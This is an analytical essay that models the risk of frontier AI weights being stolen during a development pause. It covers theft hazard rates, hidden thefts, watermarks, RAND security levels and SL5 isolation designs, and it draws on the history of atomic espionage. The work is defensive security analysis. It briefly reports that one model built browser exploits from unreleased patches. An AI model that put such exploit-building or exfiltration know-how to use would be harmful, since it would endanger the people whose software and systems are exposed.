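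Bogaart and colleagues described a test of this kind. GLM-5.3, which was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and worked out which flaws they repaired. GLM-5.3 was already old by the standards of the 2026 race between AI companies, but its age did not protect people whose browsers lacked the fixes.

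The extra danger from a theft ends in one of two ways. Defenders may close the weaknesses that the model can exploit, as Firefox's users do when they install a fix. Or a model with the same abilities may become available to everyone, so a thief gains nothing by stealing one. V(t) then falls to zero because it counts only the extra harm from the theft, but the danger to the public has grown. AISI described the result as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted in The Decoder. AISI treats the lag of open models as advance notice of when these abilities will be available without safeguards, which gives defenders a deadline for closing the weaknesses.

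A small lasting danger can make up most of the expected loss when a model is withheld for a long time. Suppose 70% of V₀ comes from the thief's lead, which halves every six months, and 30% comes from dangerous abilities that stay equally harmful. At a 2% monthly hazard rate, the expected loss over three years is 26% of V₀, compared with 15% if all of V₀ came from the lead. The lasting danger accounts for 60% of that 26% loss.

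A coordinated pause can reduce this part too, if defenders use the time to repair their software, as the firms with early access to Mythos were meant to. If by the second year they have fixed every important weakness a model can find, its theft in the third year does far less harm, even though no better model exists. This is much more plausible for software than for weapons. Software companies can send out a fix within days, but a defence against a new disease may take years to develop, and a model that helps someone design such a disease could stay dangerous throughout the pause.

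### Why thieves may hurry

So far these examples have kept the hazard rate constant while the value of the weights fell. But a thief who expects the value to fall has good reason to act quickly. Suppose again that an operation costs $10 million, has a one in ten chance of success and targets weights worth $300 million on the first day. If the value halves every six months, the expected gain falls from $30 million for an immediate theft to $10 million for one that takes nine and a half months. An operation that takes longer than that is not worth starting. At 18 months, the expected gain is less than $4 million.

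A unilateral pause should therefore lead thieves to favor fast operations over slow ones. It may also lead them to take more risks, such as copying the weights quickly over a network when slower copying would be harder to notice. A developer would then see the most attempts in the first months, when the weights are worth most.

Such a rush can raise the expected loss even when the total chance of theft is lower. Suppose the hazard rate is 4% a month for six months and 0.5% after that, with the value still halving every six months. The chance of theft over three years is 32%, compared with 51% at a constant 2%. But the expected loss is 17% of V₀ instead of 15%, because most of the risk comes early, while the model is still valuable.

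Thieves may misjudge how fast the value will fall, since they can't see how good the withheld model is or what rivals are about to release. Some will want the weights for purposes that don't depend on the model being ahead of its rivals. In a coordinated pause that everyone expects to last, thieves have much less reason to hurry. They can wait for a careless employee or a new software flaw, and the developer can't count on them losing interest.

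## Thefts that nobody notices

Somebody may copy the weights in the first year of a pause, and the owner may not find out until the third year, if ever. The detection lag is the time between a theft and the owner learning of it. It can be longer than the dwell time, which ends when the defender finds the intruder. If an intruder copies the weights, deletes the traces and leaves, the defender has nobody to find in the network, and the lag continues until other evidence turns up.

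A thief who copies model weights leaves the originals in place, so the owner finds nothing missing. The owner can detect the theft only from traces the copying left or from what the thief later does with the copy.

Some thefts become known because someone shares the model publicly. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that an anonymous user uploaded the leaked Mistral model to Hugging Face. A state that steals a frontier model has good reasons to keep the theft secret. Banerjee points out that exposure would harm the state diplomatically and lead the victim to tighten its security. The owner could also recognise the model if the thief offered it to the public. A coordinated pause adds another reason for secrecy, because the other participants will keep pausing only while they believe that everyone else is too.

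*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) explains that any detection scheme makes a thief choose between speed and secrecy. Someone who copies 1% of the weights each month may finish with a model that is out of date. That prospect deters thieves much less in a coordinated pause, when nobody is training a better model.

### How much two quiet years prove

When an owner has had no alarm, either nobody has stolen the weights or somebody has and the owner doesn't know yet. Let h be the monthly hazard rate of theft, and let d be the monthly rate at which the owner discovers a theft that has already happened, so that the average detection lag is 1/d. After T months,

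chance of no theft = e^(−hT)

chance of an undiscovered theft = h/(d − h) × (e^(−hT) − e^(−dT))

To get the second formula, we take the density of a theft at time u, he^(−hu), multiply it by the chance that the owner still hasn't noticed by time T, e^(−d(T − u)), and integrate over every u at which the theft could have happened. The chance that a copy is out, given no alarm, is the second formula divided by the sum of the two formulas.

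Take a theft rate of 1% a month and an average lag of 13 months, which is close to the 393-day average for BRICKSTORM. Both are illustrations, and the BRICKSTORM figure measures dwell time in intrusions that somebody eventually found. Among 1,000 developers that each hold a model for two years, the numbers work out as follows:

- About 787 have had no theft, because e^(−0.24) is 0.787.
- The other 213 have had a theft. Of these, 119 know about it and 94 do not.
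- That leaves 881 developers without an alarm, and 94 of the 881, or about 11%, have lost their weights.

If half of all thefts are never detected, about 107 of the 213 thefts will stay hidden, and another 47 have not been discovered yet. That makes 154 undiscovered thefts among 940 developers that have had no alarm, or about 16%.

| Time without an alarm | Chance of theft, ignoring the silence | Copy already out, if every theft comes to light eventually | Copy already out, if half never do |
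|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.0% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 12 months | 11% | 7.6% | 9.5% |
| 24 months | 21% | 11% | 16% |
| 36 months | 30% | 12% | 22% |
| 60 months | 45% | 13% | 33% |

Three months without a discovered theft is almost no evidence that none has occurred, because most thefts would not have been discovered yet. Over a longer pause, the risk depends on whether some thefts are never discovered. If every theft is eventually discovered, the chance that a copy has been stolen without the owner's knowledge levels off at the monthly theft rate multiplied by the average number of months before discovery, here 1% × 13, or 13%. Halving that lag would halve the limit. If half of all thefts are never discovered, the chance keeps rising with each year that passes without a discovery. Nobody knows what share of weight thefts would stay hidden.

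### Logs, decoys and foreign intelligence

Logs may not reveal a theft, because intruders can stay in a network longer than its logs are kept. Mandiant also noted that some network devices have so little storage that investigators may find hardly any trace of an intruder on them.

A decoy can raise the alarm much sooner. The developer might create a file that looks like the weights but that nobody has a legitimate reason to open, so any attempt to read it is suspicious. The FBI used a paper decoy in 1949, after decoded Soviet cables had exposed Judith Coplon, an employee of the US Justice Department. Klehr and Haynes (2019) describe in *Project SOLO and the Seborers* how an FBI agent wrote a memo that falsely named a lawyer for the Soviet trade agency as a government informant. Coplon stole the memo, and agents arrested her while she was meeting a Soviet employee of the United Nations.

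In that case the FBI already had a suspect, whereas a decoy among model weights has to catch someone the developer doesn't suspect. It won't catch an insider who knows which file is real. The longer a pause lasts, the more people are likely to learn about the decoy, so the developer would need to replace it from time to time.

A government may also learn from its own spies that another state has the weights. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined a scenario in *AI Emergency Preparedness* in which a US developer stops work on a powerful model for at least a few months and a foreign power steals the weights, probably with an insider's help. They judged that a theft is easier to detect after it has happened, but that detecting it then is less useful, so they wanted intelligence agencies to look for signs that someone was planning one.

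A rival's sudden progress is weaker evidence because it has other explanations. The rival could have distilled a model that is on the market. Even if the model was withheld, the rival might have made its own discovery or trained a new model in secret. If a developer puts the chance of an undiscovered theft at 11%, and a rival then makes a leap that is three times as likely with the weights as without them, the estimate should rise only to about 27%. A thief who quietly uses the model to find software flaws may show no progress.

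### Watermarks in the weights

A forensic watermark is a hidden pattern of small changes to the weights that identifies a particular copy. In January 2026 Brown and colleagues tested one that holds 128 bits, enough to record when and where the developer made that copy. If the developer marks every server's copy differently, it can tell which server a stolen copy came from. If it also renews the marks regularly, it can tell roughly when the copy was stolen.

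The method spreads the message over randomly chosen weights in one layer of the model and adds an error-correcting code, so the owner can still read the message if some bits change. Computing the mark took a tenth of a second on a single AI chip. The researchers then trained the marked model on another 1.2 million tokens, as a thief might do to adapt it. Fewer than 3% of the raw bits were wrong, and the code recovered the message without error.

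This is good evidence that a watermark survives light, ordinary retraining. But the researchers didn't test deliberate attempts to remove it, and a thief has reason to try. A thief might also compress the weights heavily to copy them faster. In the same paper's compression experiments, repairing a small model took a billion tokens of training, over 800 times as many as the watermark test used.

The owner also needs access to the suspect model's weights to read the mark. A state that has stolen a model would be very unlikely to hand over the weights, so this kind of watermark is most useful after a public leak, a police raid or an agreed inspection.

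Other methods need less access. *SEAL* (2025) describes a watermark that the owner can check either in the weights or by querying the suspect model. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes one that the owner can detect from generated text alone. It is for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token. An owner may not need to plant a watermark at all. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* describes a test for traces of the order in which a model received its training data, and one version of the test also works from text alone.

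All these methods depend on the thief letting others see some of the model's output. A company that sold access to a stolen model would give the owner plenty of output to test, but an intelligence service that ran the model on an isolated network, and used it only to plan break-ins, might not expose any.

### Soviet spies at Los Alamos

Soviet spying on the American atomic bomb program shows how long a theft can go undetected. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, joined Britain's atomic project in 1941 and moved to the United States in 1943 to work on the Manhattan Project. The National Archives in London date his spying from 1942 to 1949.

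In 1944 the Manhattan Project's internal history concluded that quick action had stopped any substantial amount of information from reaching foreign spies. Fuchs had been spying for about two years by then. Aftergood (2014) published the missing page containing this claim in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*. The page also praised the skill of the project's security agents, who had detected some attempts at espionage and took this as a sign that they were succeeding.

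The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, 49 months after the first American test, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). Weeks later, American codebreakers read a 1944 Soviet message that led to Fuchs, as Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets* recounts. He confessed on 27 January 1950, according to Time, and on 1 March a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

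Fuchs was one of four known Soviet spies at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that built the bomb. Klehr and Haynes identified the fourth, Oscar Seborer, from FBI files.

| Spy | When he passed on secrets | When the authorities found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | 1942 to 1949 | Late 1949 | 1950 |
| David Greenglass | During the Second World War | 1950 | 1950 |
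| Theodore Hall | From 1944 | About 1950 | 1995 |
| Oscar Seborer | 1944 to 1946 | 1954 to 1955 | 2019 |

The authorities caught Fuchs through decrypted Soviet cables, not through security at the laboratories. Soviet officials had made a mistake in encrypting the cables, which let American and British codebreakers read some of them from 1946 onwards. OSTI's *The Venona Intercepts*, a US Department of Energy history, notes that only messages sent up to 1945 were vulnerable. Without that mistake, the detection lags would probably have been much longer. Some of the spies in the cables remain unidentified.

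Governments also could not always prove the thefts they knew about. The National Archives note that the investigation of Fuchs produced no evidence of its own, so his conviction rested entirely on his confession. The US government never prosecuted Hall, because the decoded cables were too valuable to reveal in court and it had too little other evidence. A government that learned of a weight theft from a secret source could similarly struggle to convince its partners in a pause.

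The comparison fails in several ways. Fuchs and the others passed on knowledge, which the Soviet Union still had to turn into reactors, plutonium and a working bomb. Stolen weights are a finished product that a thief with suitable chips can run straight away, so the same lag would do more harm. But the spies could carry secrets in their heads or on paper, while weights run to terabytes and can carry a watermark. A nuclear test is hard to hide, whereas running a model on a few chips produces no comparable signal. The United States also kept advancing while the Soviet Union caught up, which the honest members of a coordinated pause would not do.

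### A pause that fails in silence

In a silent failure, the pause formally continues, but someone has a stolen copy of the model and the other parties do not know. The honest parties keep making the sacrifices the pause requires while the thief uses and perhaps improves the model. They may also make worse decisions, such as extending the pause because they think it is working.

A thief gains more from a longer pause. At the rates used above, a thief who steals the weights during a one-year pause can use them for an average of 4.6 months before the owner finds out or the pause ends. In a three-year pause, the average is 8.9 months, or 19 months if the owner never finds out.

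Discovering a theft may end the agreement. The victim may blame the wrong country, or others may suspect that the victim deliberately let its weights be stolen to help an ally. Even honest partners can fall out. *What's the Context?* (2020), a British government history article, describes how the exposure of Fuchs shook Anglo-American atomic cooperation, although neither government had stolen anything from the other.

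Evidence of a theft is especially hard to handle when it arrives years late. By then the thief may have used the model to develop better methods, which will remain useful even if the thief deletes the weights. The other parties have to judge whether staying in the agreement leaves them further behind each month, without knowing how far ahead the thief is.

### Stolen copies and secret training

A participant can also break a pause by training a new model in secret, and much of the work on verifying agreements aims to prevent this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above a certain amount of computation, track AI chips, and allow no more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip, outside monitored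 sites. Inspectors would visit data centres and interview researchers.

These checks are suited to detecting secret training because it needs a lot of equipment and rare skills. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but can run on a cluster of a few. Sixteen standard H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory in total, enough to hold the leading open models, whose weights take up roughly one terabyte. A thief could therefore run a stolen model of that size without exceeding the limit in Scher and colleagues' plan.

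A few chips may be enough to search for software flaws or help design a weapon, but speeding up a whole country's AI research would take many copies of the model and many chips for experiments. Training a much better successor would probably also take enough chips for inspectors to notice. Chip monitoring therefore limits what a thief can do with stolen weights, even if it can't detect the theft itself.

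Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours a halt, concludes that it is far easier to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model. Deleting one afterwards might not reassure other countries, because training leaves many copies on different machines, the developer could secretly keep one, and a thief could have taken another before any monitoring began. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a future in which countries delete every copy of a dangerous system. Barnett considers proving such a deletion an unsolved problem. If a pause begins after the dangerous model exists, the participating countries may never be sure that nobody else has a copy.

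### Planning for an undiscovered theft

Regular, thorough reviews can find thefts that everyday monitoring missed. Suppose a developer detects no thefts for two years, then carries out a review that finds 80% of thefts that left a trace. If every theft leaves a trace and the review finds nothing, the chance that a copy of the weights has been stolen falls from 11% to about 2%. If half of all thefts leave no trace, the chance falls only from 16% to 13%. Reviews are therefore most useful when the developer also improves its records by keeping logs for longer and giving each copy its own watermark.

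Outside inspectors could make the results more believable to others. Wasil and colleagues recommended placing government inspectors permanently inside AI companies, as the United States does at nuclear plants. In a coordinated pause, some inspectors might come from rival countries, and they would learn how the developer guards its weights. The parties could limit what these inspectors learn by letting them check security records and chip use but not access the weights. But reading a forensic watermark requires examining the suspect model itself, and a state that stole the weights can refuse to allow that.

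A plan that assumes a leak has already happened is useful even if nobody ever proves it. The developer and its government could use the withheld model to find and fix the flaws that a thief would exploit. Wasil and colleagues wanted governments to write emergency plans, decide what would trigger them, and hold regular drills. For a coordinated pause, such a plan should include a way for a victim to report a theft without automatically taking the blame, because a company that fears punishment may not report it.

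A fixed end date limits how long honest parties can stay paused without knowing about a theft. It also gives them a set time for a full review before they decide whether to renew. However, ending the pause doesn't take the copy away from the thief, and the work the pause was meant to allow may be unfinished. Scher and colleagues thought that even five years might not be enough to make advanced AI safe, so they designed their agreement to allow a much longer halt. A renewable term is a reasonable compromise if the parties actually use the review to decide whether to renew.

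The main objection to this planning is that it gives parties an excuse to quit. After two years without a known theft, any participant could say there was an 11% or 16% chance somebody had a copy, and nobody could prove otherwise. The parties could agree beforehand that a suspected theft leads to a joint investigation, and that only certain kinds of evidence, such as a watermark in an inspected model, release them from their promises. But if they set the standard that high, a government with reliable secret intelligence might be unable to meet it, as in Hall's case, and might leave anyway.

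Scher and colleagues acknowledged that leaders may weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. An 11% chance of an undiscovered theft is a weak reason to leave, because it is still much more likely that nobody has stolen the weights. Even a confirmed theft is not a conclusive reason, since a country that resumes training will soon have a better model for somebody to steal.

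## The security level that a short or a long pause requires

A developer can also start from the total risk of theft it will accept, and work out how good its security has to be. If R is that total, and the monthly risk stays constant over a pause of n months, the monthly risk can be at most

1 − (1 − R)^(1/n)

| Length of pause | Highest monthly risk for a 1% total | For a 10% total | For a 25% total |
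|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1% | 10% | 25% |
| 12 months | 0.08% | 0.87% | 2.4% |
| 36 months | 0.03% | 0.29% | 0.80% |
| 60 months | 0.02% | 0.18% | 0.48% |

To keep the total risk of theft at 10%, a three-year pause needs a monthly risk about 34 times lower than a one-month pause does. The 10% is only an illustration. A government might insist on 1% for a model that could help someone design a pandemic virus.

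The total risk also has to include thefts from before the pause. If there is already a 5% chance that somebody has a copy, a 10% total over three years allows a theft risk of 0.15% a month instead of 0.29%. If that chance is already 10%, no level of security during the pause can meet the target.

These limits treat a theft in the last month as just as harmful as one in the first, which is reasonable for a coordinated pause. In a unilateral pause, the model soon falls behind its rivals, so the developer may prefer to limit the expected loss. Suppose the harm from a theft halves every six months, and the developer wants to keep the expected loss below 10% of the harm from a theft on the first day. It can accept a monthly theft risk of about 1.6% for a one-year pause and 1.3% for a pause of three or five years. Extending a unilateral pause beyond one year therefore requires only slightly better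 security, whereas extending a coordinated pause from one year to five requires reducing the monthly risk to a fifth.

### Why RAND's levels have no monthly rates

RAND (2024) did not attach a probability to any security level, so nobody can look up which level meets these limits. For example, RAND wrote that SL4 "can likely thwart most" standard operations by leading states, but did not quantify "likely" or "most". It offered its lists of measures as rough benchmarks, not as a complete standard, and warned that even deciding whether a real system meets a level can be controversial.

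Companies' own rules are no more exact. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' safety policies, quotes Anthropic's aim of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" and criticises the company for not setting a quantitative threshold.

To turn a security level into a monthly rate of theft, an analyst would need to know how many operations of each class target the developer's weights and what share of them get past defences at that level. RAND's feasibility scores don't give that share, because they assume a victim with only SL1 security. The analyst would need to score the same attacks against SL3, SL4 and SL5 systems, and to allow for weaknesses that several attackers could exploit and for changes over time.

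The next table shows the share of operations that the defences would have to stop to keep the total risk at 10%. It assumes that operations arrive at random and succeed independently. Both frequencies are invented.

| Length of pause | If one operation a year targets the weights | If ten a year do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Any share will do | 87% |
| 12 months | 89% | 98.9% |
| 36 months | 96.5% | 99.65% |
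| 60 months | 97.9% | 99.8% |

With an average of one operation a year, the chance that one arrives in a given month is only 8%, so a one-month pause meets the target with no defences against that class. A system that stops nine in ten operations would fit RAND's description of stopping "most" of them. Over three years, the risk of theft from such a system would be 26% with one operation a year and 95% with ten.

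Realistic tests could help to measure the share of operations that succeed, though they are much better at finding weaknesses than at proving that the share is low. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, wants US intelligence agencies and the military's Cyber Command to attack important AI systems every quarter, using the same methods as a hostile state. But 12 tests without a success would rule out only success rates above about 22%. A three-year pause with one operation a year requires that fewer than 3.5% of operations succeed. Showing this would take 84 failed attempts in a row, or 21 years of quarterly tests.

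Expert judgement doesn't fill the gap either, because RAND's interviewees disagreed so much about the higher security levels. They agreed more about which measures belong at each level than about which measures improve security most. Some thought a cap on outgoing data was extremely useful, while others thought it was ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

Disagreement about the monthly risk of theft matters far more for a long pause than for a short one. Suppose one expert puts a system's monthly risk at 0.1% and another puts it at 3%. Over one month, their forecasts differ by about three percentage points. Over three years, the first expert would expect a 3.5% chance of theft and the second a 67% chance.

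### A two-year test for resisting a state

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has defined "state-proof" security as a level at which a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights would have an 80% to 90% chance of failing over two years. He gave this definition in an online comment on a plan for handling AI that makes AI research ten times as fast, and he thought it corresponded roughly to SL5.

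His two-year figures imply a monthly risk of 0.4% to 0.9% if the rate is constant. The table extends his figures to longer pauses. The last column is based instead on a thief who starts on the first day and has to complete three stages of equal average length, as in the earlier example of a staged attack.

| Length of pause | Chance of no theft at a constant rate | Chance of no theft with a three-stage attack |
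|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 80% to 90% | 80% to 90% |
| 3 years | 72% to 85% | 60% to 77% |
| 5 years | 57% to 77% | 26% to 48% |

Even the upper end of Greenblatt's range meets a 10% target for only two years. The definition also covers only one effort by one state. If two states each made such an effort independently, the chance that both failed over two years would be 64% to 81%. A developer that wants to hold a model for five years therefore needs considerably stronger security than this definition of state-proof requires.

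A commenter using the name jbash, who had worked in formal computer security, replied that nobody could achieve even the two-year figure. The dispute was partly a misunderstanding, because jbash at first took "top priority" to mean one of the Chinese state's three most important goals, on a par with its own survival. Greenblatt explained that he meant one of the three most important cyberattacks of the year, in line with RAND's OC5 class. jbash still thought it unreasonable to expect a developer to protect a file in use against such an attack for two years.

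One of jbash's reasons was that RAND's measures do not cover several standard spying techniques. Another was that no company would adopt the measures RAND lists, especially complete isolation and strict control of suppliers. In jbash's experience, organisations ask for a high level of assurance, refuse to do what it takes, and then introduce a much weaker substitute that they call equivalent. jbash argued that security on the necessary scale would more or less shut a developer down and hand the lead to a rival that did without it. jbash therefore preferred preparing for the harm after a theft to trying to persuade companies to prevent one.

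Neither of them had data on how often top-priority operations fail, so we can't tell from the exchange whether the two-year figure is realistic. The argument about adoption is stronger, because it fits how developers behave today, but it depends on the premise that they are racing. In a coordinated pause, a developer that slows its work to protect its weights doesn't fall behind the others, provided they keep to the agreement. The argument applies much more to a developer that pauses unilaterally, although that developer has already accepted some loss of ground.

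Greenblatt also thought the industry was not on track for SL5, and he expected a huge scramble when companies came to need it. He thought they might soon need to resist an operation larger than any state has mounted before, which is beyond what SL5 is meant to stop.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

The grades of SL3 or just below for OpenAI and Anthropic come from a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) states that the newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not independently verify the report. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems.

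That is a reasonable objection to the exact grade, because an outside reviewer can miss both defences and holes. But it has little bearing on whether Anthropic could stop a leading state, which the company had already addressed in its risk report of August 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic designed its protections against criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, and left sophisticated insiders, and states that use new chains of secret software flaws, outside their scope. Anthropic added that no frontier developer meets the higher standard of protecting against those threats.

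Anthropic listed ten controls on its weights, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access, and a requirement that administrators log in again every hour. Some of these resemble measures from RAND's higher levels. But the published version blacks out caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell how complete the controls are.

The company also expects theft to become harder to prevent. It keeps adding computing sites, some with less mature security than others, and AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defences can adapt. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive by comparison as the company blocks distillation and checks its customers more strictly. A coordinated pause would ease the first two problems, because developers would need fewer new sites and would stop building stronger models. Withholding a model, however,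 makes stealing it even more attractive.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) points out that the reported security levels apply to the companies as a whole, not to their models. A developer at SL3 could therefore keep one withheld model on a better-protected system, which should be much easier than raising the whole company to SL4.

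SL3 may be good enough for a brief pause but is very unlikely to be enough for a long one. Suppose, for illustration, that one serious state operation a year, on average, targets the weights and has an even chance of getting past SL3. The risk of theft is then 4% over one month, 39% over one year and 78% over three years. It reaches 10% after about two and a half months.

These figures may be too pessimistic. At that rate, the 25 laboratory-years in the earlier estimate would have produced about 12 thefts. No thefts are publicly known, which would be reasonably likely only if at least three-quarters of thefts stay secret. That is possible for thefts by states.

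### What SL5 would take, and by when

RAND concluded in 2024 that ordinary commercial products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. SL5 therefore requires a separate network, and most of the work since then has gone into designing one that people can still use.

In the SL5 task force's draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues describe two kinds of isolation. The first is a network that has no connection to the outside world but can link several buildings through encrypted lines. The second is a set of "weight enclaves" within that network, the only places where machines can read the weights. Each enclave must fit inside one building. A physical limit on outgoing data should prevent exfiltration even if the other defences fail, and anything too large for that limit must leave on encrypted drives.

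This would seriously restrict a company developing new models. When training runs across several sites, the machines must exchange large amounts of data, which may be impossible if the data has to be carried on drives. A paused developer doesn't need to train this way, and it can still run the model, study its internal workings and make small changes to it inside an enclave, as long as it uses only tested and signed code.

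RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly on the value of confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it, but the hardware is not fully ready. Thiergart and colleagues found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the host computer's main processor for part of this protection, and that commercial designs are not meant to resist physical attacks on the chip. They were also unsure whether encrypted lines between distant buildings could withstand a leading state. A paused developer could avoid needing such lines by keeping its enclave, offices and researchers on one site.

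The task force is aiming for 2028 or 2029. RAND's August 2026 design for secure data centres gives a more optimistic date because it covers only running models that have finished training. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, devices that let information travel in only one direction. Engineers would also use mathematical proofs to check that critical components behave as intended.

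RAND considers it possible to build such centres today with proven technology, provided they have limited communication with the outside, fixed software, and tight restrictions on entry. These conditions rule out most commercial services but suit a withheld model fairly well. Fixed software could still frustrate safety researchers, who often need to change their tools as they learn more. RAND also recommended detailed design work and prototypes first, so a centre would not be ready for a developer that had to pause next month.

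Government help may also be necessary. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a two- to three-year US programme in which the White House would coordinate the defence, energy and intelligence agencies. The programme would cover hardware, software, staff, buildings and shared services such as threat intelligence. The government would first build small prototype data centres that could run models but not train them from scratch. Full-scale centres would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and private companies would help operate them.

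The prototypes matter most for a sudden pause. Nevo wants them to double as emergency shelters for models found after training to need the highest protection. A developer that stopped because of an alarming test result would have such a model, and could keep it in a small centre without waiting for the expensive ones.

Nevo doubts that companies will pay for all this on their own. They bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft, and a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind those that don't. Transformer's *America’s sloppiness could boost China’s AI race* reports that Anthropic pointed to competitive pressure when it weakened its safety commitments earlier in 2026. A coordinated pause would remove much of that pressure, but the developer would still have to pay for security that mainly benefits others.

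### Upgrading after the pause has begun

If the task force meets its target in mid-2028 and switching to SL5 then takes six months, a developer that begins a three-year pause in January 2027 could have SL5 running in January 2029. It would then spend 24 months of the pause with weaker security and only 12 months with the stronger kind. Suppose that the monthly theft risk is 3% before the upgrade and 0.4% after it. The chance that the weights are still safe at the end is

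0.97^24 × 0.996^12 = 0.481 × 0.953 = 0.459

so the chance of theft is 54%. The first 24 months account for 52 percentage points and the last 12 for only two. The table compares this plan with some alternatives, all at invented rates.

| Plan for a three-year pause | Chance of theft before the upgrade | Chance of theft over the whole pause |
|---|---|---|
| No upgrade, 3% a month throughout | | 67% |
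| 24 months at 3%, then 12 at 0.4% | 52% | 54% |
| 24 months at 3%, then 12 with no risk at all | 52% | 52% |
| 6 months at 3%, then 30 at 0.4% | 17% | 26% |
| 24 months at 1%, then 12 at 0.4% | 21% | 25% |

Perfect security in the third year would lower the total risk of theft by only two percentage points. Cutting the first phase from 24 months to six, or its monthly risk from 3% to 1%, would roughly halve the total. Interim measures may therefore reduce the risk more than a better final facility would, even if they leave the developer well short of SL5.

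At a 3% monthly risk of theft, a developer reaches a total risk of 10% in about three and a half months. It would exceed that total even if it could switch on SL5 within six months, as the task force intends. The developer therefore has to prepare before the pause, reduce the risk immediately by other means, or accept a higher total.

Moving to a new site can also create opportunities for theft, because someone has to copy the weights there and staff may overlook copies on the old machines. An intruder who has already stolen the weights still has them after the move. A short first phase is therefore valuable only if the developer deletes the old copies and checks for earlier thefts.

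These examples assume that the model stays in use during the first phase. A developer with nowhere secure to run the model could instead remove it from its machines until a secure place is ready.

### A model in storage and a model in use

The risk of theft depends heavily on what a developer does with the model during the pause. RAND considered five settings for a model: training, research, use inside the company, sale over the internet and operation on another organisation's premises. During a pause, a developer can stop several of these and keep the model only for research, or put it into storage. The monthly rates in the next table are invented to illustrate how much this choice could matter.

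| What the developer does with the model | Monthly risk | Over one year | Over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores it offline | 0.05% | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Studies it on an isolated network | 0.4% | 4.7% | 13% |
| Uses it throughout the company | 1% | 11% | 30% |
| Serves it to customers | 3% | 31% | 67% |

A model could be stored offline on encrypted drives in a guarded vault, with the key split between several people. An intruder in the company's network could not reach the drives, and a secret software flaw would be little use against equipment that is switched off. Guards can also count the sealed drives, so the theft of one should be discovered sooner than a copy made over a network.

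Insiders or intruders could still steal weights stored offline, and offline storage doesn't protect copies kept elsewhere. The developer could also lose access to the model. RAND's SL5 measures include having no backup way to recover a lost key, because a thief could use it too. If too many keyholders lost their parts of the key, nobody could decrypt the weights.

By contrast, a model that serves customers has to stay connected to the internet. RAND exempted production use from the strict isolation of SL5 and called for more research into how a company could serve customers at that level. A developer that keeps selling a model during a pause therefore can't rely on the isolation that makes SL5 plausible.

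Many withheld models fall in between, because a company may refuse to release a model and still use it every day. Anthropic's August report described an unreleased Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff used it "heavily" for coding, tasks that AI agents carry out, and producing data. Anthropic had no plans to release the model and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release.

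Model 2 would also be a valuable target. It scored 62.8% on Anthropic's test of how well a model can replace the company's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). The same article argues that it would be extremely bad if Model 2 were stolen, and criticises Anthropic for treating attacks by states as out of scope. Anthropic is withholding the model, but its weights stay on working machines because employees and AI agents use it daily.

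Giving outside workers access can create further openings, as the unauthorised use of Mythos in April 2026 showed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a software flaw let contractors at data-labelling companies reach the preview version for about two weeks, although nobody took the weights. They could not have reached a model in offline storage.

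The drawback of storage is that nobody can study the model. If the pause is meant to find out whether the model is safe, locking it away for three years would defeat the purpose. The developer also couldn't use the model to find and fix flaws in its own software.

One compromise is to run the model only for planned periods of research. Suppose researchers use it on an isolated network for three months of each year, at a monthly risk of 0.4%, and store it offline for the other nine, at 0.05%. The three-year risk falls from 13% to about 5%, which is within a 10% limit on total risk, and researchers still get a total of nine months with the model over the three years.

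The saving depends on the research machines being free of malicious software at the start of each research period. An intruder who hid such software on them in the first year could wait for the model to return in the second. The developer would need to rebuild the machines from trusted software before each period and wipe every working copy of the model afterwards. Each transfer in and out of storage also gives an insider an opportunity to steal the model, so many short sessions could be riskier than a few long ones.

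Some research can't wait nine months, and researchers may not know in advance which experiments they will need. Thiergart and colleagues' design therefore allows continuous work in the enclave, but at SL5 this requires a facility that nobody has built yet. A developer that has to start a pause before such a facility exists could store its strongest model and begin safety research on an older model that thieves have less reason to steal. The results may not carry over to the stronger model, so the researchers will eventually have to take it out of storage.
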